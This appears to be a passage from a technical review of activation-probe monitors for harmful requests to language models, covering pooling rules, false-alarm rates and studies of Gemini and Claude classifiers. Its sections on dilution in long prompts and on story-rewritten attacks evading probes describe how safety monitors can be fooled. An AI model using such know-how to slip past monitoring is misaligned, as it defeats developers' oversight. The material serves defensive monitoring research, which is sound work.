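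Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones. In a million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 that are harmful. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, about 8% of its alarms are correct.

A high AUROC does not guarantee good performance at low false-alarm rates. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could have serious real-world consequences. The mean AUROC on six outside test sets was above 0.91, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language model tested as a classifier caught 55%.

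Some researchers therefore report a log-space AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below about 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless texts, even if the monitor raises no false alarms on any of them.

### Five pooling rules

Let $s_t$ be the probe's score at position $t$ and $T$ the number of tokens so far. A pooling rule turns these scores into one:

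| Rule | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| last token | $s_T$ |
| mean | $\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$ |
| maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| rolling window of $w$ tokens | $\max_{t \ge w} \frac{1}{w} \sum_{k=0}^{w-1} s_{t-k}$ |
| attention-weighted | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t s_t$, with $a_t = e^{q \cdot x_t} / \sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot x_j}$ |

In the last rule, $x_t$ is the model's state and $q$ is a vector that the probe learns, so the weights $a_t$ are not the model's own attention weights. A variant, the softmax rule, computes the weights from the scores $s_t$. Some monitors replace the rolling window with an exponential moving average, $E_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha) E_{t-1}$, and take its maximum. Updating the average requires storing only one number between tokens.

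A monitor that acts the first time its score crosses the threshold effectively takes the maximum score over time, whichever rule it uses to compute each score. A last-token probe that runs after every new token is therefore equivalent to the maximum rule when used this way.

### An example with 1,000 tokens

Suppose a probe wrongly scores 0.1% of harmless tokens above the threshold, and these errors are independent. Under the maximum rule, the chance of a false alarm in a harmless text of 1,000 tokens is

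$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

To bring this down to 1%, the error rate per token would have to be about 0.001%.

Real errors are correlated, because neighbouring states share most of their context. If the same number of errors came in runs of 20 tokens, only about 5% of texts would contain any. But a rolling window is much better at removing isolated errors than long runs of them. The runs also probably occur mostly in texts on certain subjects, such as biology, so users who write about those subjects would get most of the false alarms.

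Now suppose ten consecutive tokens in the middle of a text are harmful and score 5, and the other 990 score 0. The table compares this with a harmless text in which a single stray token scores 5. For the attention-weighted rule, suppose also that each high-scoring token gets 99 times the weight of an ordinary one.

| Rule | Ten harmful tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| last token | 0 | 0 |
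| mean | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| maximum | 5 | 5 |
| rolling window of 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| rolling window of 40 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| attention-weighted | 2.5 | 0.45 |

The last-token rule can detect the passage only if the final state still holds information about it, which the causal mask allows but doesn't guarantee. A short window and the attention-weighted rule both separate the two texts well, but the maximum rule can't distinguish them. However, the attention weights must add up to one over the whole text, so the attention-weighted score for the harmful passage would fall from 2.5 to 0.05 if the text had 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000.

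The mean over all tokens works better than the highest window mean when the evidence is spread across the text. Suppose each token scores 0.2 on average in a harmful text and 0 in a harmless one, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The mean over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.03, so the difference is clear. The mean over a 10-token window has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the highest of many such means will usually exceed 0.2 even in a harmless text.

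### The best rule depends on where the evidence is

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for combining information across tokens. The attention-weighted, softmax and mean rules did best, and the last-token rule did consistently poorly. The researchers suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. On one set of medical dialogues, the maximum and rolling-window rules did nearly as well as the best rules, perhaps because particular words indicated the stakes. Bajwa and Poesio found a similar pattern on Llama 3.1 8B. On real conversations, their high-stakes probes had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 using every token and 0.69 using only the last token.

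The results of two other studies conflict with these and with each other. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. Averaging over only the response tokens raised the mean's AUROC to 0.932, so most of its gap with the last token came from including tokens outside the response. No text in that test was longer than 512 tokens.

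*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies hallucination detection in long answers, where a single invented fact may take up only a few tokens. The maximum rule performed best in all six combinations of model and length limit. With answers of up to 1,024 tokens, it outperformed probes at fixed positions by 6.8 to 21.8 AUROC points. In one model, its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 points at a limit of 256 tokens to 12.1 points at 1,024, as expected if longer answers dilute the evidence.

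Stability also matters for a monitor that reports a running score. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked probe scores through a model's reasoning and found that the maximum and average scores were stable, but the last-token score was not. A last-token probe reads a new position after each token, so its score can reflect the latest word as much as the conversation.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

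The clearest evidence on very long texts comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes and set all the thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on requests surrounded by code. The harmless test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

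| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| attention-weighted | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| attention-weighted within rolling windows of 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| attention-weighted, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean and the attention-weighted rule failed through dilution, as in the example with 100,000 tokens. The maximum rule failed through false positives on long prompts. Its 20-head version, which adds up 20 separately learned maxima, flagged only 1.12% of short harmless prompts. If errors were independent, the rate for prompts about 150 times as long would be 82%. A threshold for the maximum rule therefore works only for texts of roughly the length it was set on.

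Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed probe for further experiments. It computes attention weights only within each window, so text outside a window can't dilute them. Training the ordinary attention-weighted probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

No probe was best on every test, and the differences between the best new designs were not statistically significant. The windowed probe missed 42.46% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. One maximum-rule probe missed only 3.94% of these, but it flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Google drew on these findings for the probes it now uses to monitor Gemini for misuse.

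### Anthropic's streaming probes

Anthropic has published two studies of probes that detect requests about weapons. The earlier one, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), compared two probes that were trained the same way and differed only in the pooling rule used at test time. With the mean, the probe did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. With the maximum of a moving average, it did better than a classifier that used 2%. This is good evidence that the pooling rule itself matters.

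A third probe did about as well by reading from a fixed position. The researchers appended a question asking whether the input contained harmful biological information and read the model's state at the end of the question. This resembles the inserted assistant headers and the follow-up questions in the deception tests. The added question can lead the model to gather the relevant information in one place, but the model has to process the extra tokens. The researchers give illustrative figures of about 3% of the main model's computation for this probe and 0.1% for the others.

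The later study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), deals with a problem specific to streaming. The training labels describe whole conversations, but the probe has to score every prefix. Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful. If every position counts equally in training, the probe learns to give the shared opening a 50% probability of harm.

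To avoid this, they average the scores over a window of 16 tokens, giving $\bar{z}_t$, and weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe judges it:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar{z}_j}}$$

Here $y$ is the conversation's label, $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give the opening of a harmful conversation a low score with almost no increase in loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation produces a large loss. In use, a moving average replaces the window.

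Probes that used both the window and the weighting let through fewer jailbreaks than probes that used only one. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. The researchers cut the test conversations to at most 20,000 tokens, so this result provides little evidence about dilution at the lengths in the Gemini tests.

In the production system, the probe scores every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final score for those is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. On a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. The probe can therefore run at a false-alarm rate that would be unacceptable if every alarm blocked a user. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional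 classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation.

### Requiring agreement within a segment

Averaging over a short window doesn't stop a probe from reacting to keywords. McKenzie and colleagues' attention-weighted probe flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but didn't flag it once they removed the word "emergency". He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that pooling encourages such errors. Maximum and softmax rules let a few high-scoring tokens decide the outcome, and harmless discussions of biology or chemistry contain many of the same words as harmful requests.

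They changed the training in two ways. The probe still averages over 16-token windows, but its score for a conversation is the mean of the eight highest windows, a set they call $\mathcal{T}_8$:

$$z = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_8} \bar{z}_t$$

They also penalized large variation in the scores of the more suspicious windows, but only in harmless conversations. This discourages isolated spikes. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well made detection worse, probably because a harmful request and its follow-up can be far apart.

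The table gives the log-space AUROC on two biology test sets, averaged.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| weighted windows, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 65.35% | 60.87% | 70.53% |
| eight highest windows | 78.83% | 77.72% | 82.87% |
| eight highest windows and variance penalty | 82.15% | 80.47% | 84.62% |

In Llama, ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%. The detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 35.55%, which may mean percentage points, as it does for the paper's 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC. In chemistry, log-space AUROC rose much less, by about 2 to 3 points.

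It is less clear that agreement between separate pieces of evidence caused the improvement. Under the formula, a new window starts at every token, so neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. One token scoring 80 among tokens scoring 0 would raise 16 windows to a score of 5, so the eight highest windows would have the same score because of a single token. Some of the gain may therefore come from other differences between the two training losses. The variance penalty targets spikes more directly, but it contributed less.

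The effect is also smaller in the direct test of keyword sensitivity. He and colleagues generated 448 harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and translation requests, that contain alarming biological terms. On this set, their probe's AUROC was 1.53 points higher than the earlier probe's in Llama and 2.66 points higher in Qwen. Their probe ranked second among the probes in both models. It still flagged questions about how to progress in a computer game about spreading a disease, because requiring agreement doesn't help when the suspicious words recur throughout the text.

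### Probes that read the coming refusal

A probe trained on data where harm and refusal coincide may detect only the refusal, and an ordinary test can hide this. Suppose the model refuses 95 of 100 harmful test requests. A probe that detects only refusals would catch 95% of the harmful requests, but all of these are ones the model already refused. It would miss all five that the model answered.

The remedy for probes that detect refusal instead of harm is to train and test them on all four combinations of harm and refusal. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do this for part of their test by excluding refusals from their attack data, so a probe that detected only refusals could not do well. Reading at the last instruction token, as Latent Guard does, also lowers the risk, but only if the states there track harm in the model being monitored.

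The main drawback is that developers have to sample and grade replies from each model they want to monitor. A well-trained model gives few harmful answers to plain requests, so most examples of harmful answers will come from jailbreaks. The probe may then learn to detect the style of a jailbreak instead of harm, unless the data also contain harmless requests in the same style. Reporting the detection rate separately for refused and answered requests takes less work and shows whether the probe has a problem, but doesn't fix it.

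### Training at one position and deploying at another

A direction that works at one position may not work at others, because the average states and the variation around them can differ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token and applied them to every token with the maximum rule. The AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. None of the directions were fitted on all the tokens, so this doesn't show that the maximum rule is worse in general.

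In the Gemini results, Kramár and colleagues compared two probes that both used the maximum rule at test time. They had trained one with attention weights and the other with the maximum, so the comparison separates the effect of the training rule from that of the test-time rule.

| Test | Trained with attention weights | Trained with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| false alarms, long harmless prompts | 43.97% | 7.76% |
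| false alarms, multi-turn security conversations | 70.49% | 3.28% |
| short attacks missed | 8.35% | 15.31% |
| attacks rewritten as stories missed | 3.94% | 44.78% |

Matching the rules removed most of the false alarms but increased the misses. Part of this trade-off may come from each probe having its own threshold.

Template tokens can cause a similar mismatch. Bajwa and Poesio excluded template tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in their high-stakes training data, because they diluted the average. In one of their examples, 31 of the 50 tokens belong to the template. If content tokens scored 1 and template tokens scored 0, a monitor that averages over all tokens would give this prompt a score of 0.38, and would give a message with 1,000 content tokens and the same template a score of 0.97. A threshold set on short messages would be too low for long ones.

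Developers can avoid these problems by training with the template, tokens and pooling rule that the monitor will use. They then have to retrain when any of these changes, which can take far more resources for long texts, as the 22-fold increase for Gemini shows. Inserting a question or header keeps the reading position constant but adds computation and delay. Developers can also add training examples from the deployment setting. McKenzie and colleagues found that just 32 such examples improved their probes significantly, though someone has to label them.

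### Choosing the best position on the test set

Suppose none of the 864 combinations of position and layer in the 27-token example contains any signal, and a researcher tests a probe at each one on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. By chance alone, an AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{50 + 50 + 1}{12 \cdot 50 \cdot 50}} \approx 0.058$$

The highest of 864 independent results would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, or an AUROC of 0.69. The actual figure would be lower because neighbouring positions and layers are correlated, but the best result on the test set would still look like a real effect.

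Researchers also have to choose pooling rules, window lengths and random seeds. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe with 100 seeds, used validation data to pick one, and reported its result on separate test data. Another seed often did much better on the test data, so picking the seed there would have made the probes look better than they were. By contrast, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used their test set to choose the weights for combining a probe with another classifier. This probably had little effect on the result for their main combination, since equal weights did almost as well.

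The remedy is to make every choice on data outside the test set, then use the test set once. McKenzie and colleagues selected the layer by cross-validation on training data and the pooling rule on development data. They kept the attention-weighted rule even though the softmax rule scored slightly higher on the test sets. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) treats the pooling rule as part of model selection, and in one analysis it chooses the layer separately in each cross-validation fold. Repeating the search takes more computation but uses scarce data more efficiently than setting aside a fixed validation set.

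For Gemini, the validation data also came from different sources than the test data, so the test result better indicates how the probe would perform on new traffic. However, using validation data from different sources may lead to a worse choice of position or seed. Setting aside separate validation data is also hard when harmful cases are rare. With only 37 false reports, as in the study of deceptive agents, an even split would leave 18 or 19 for the final test, and a single missed case would change the detection rate by more than 5 percentage points.
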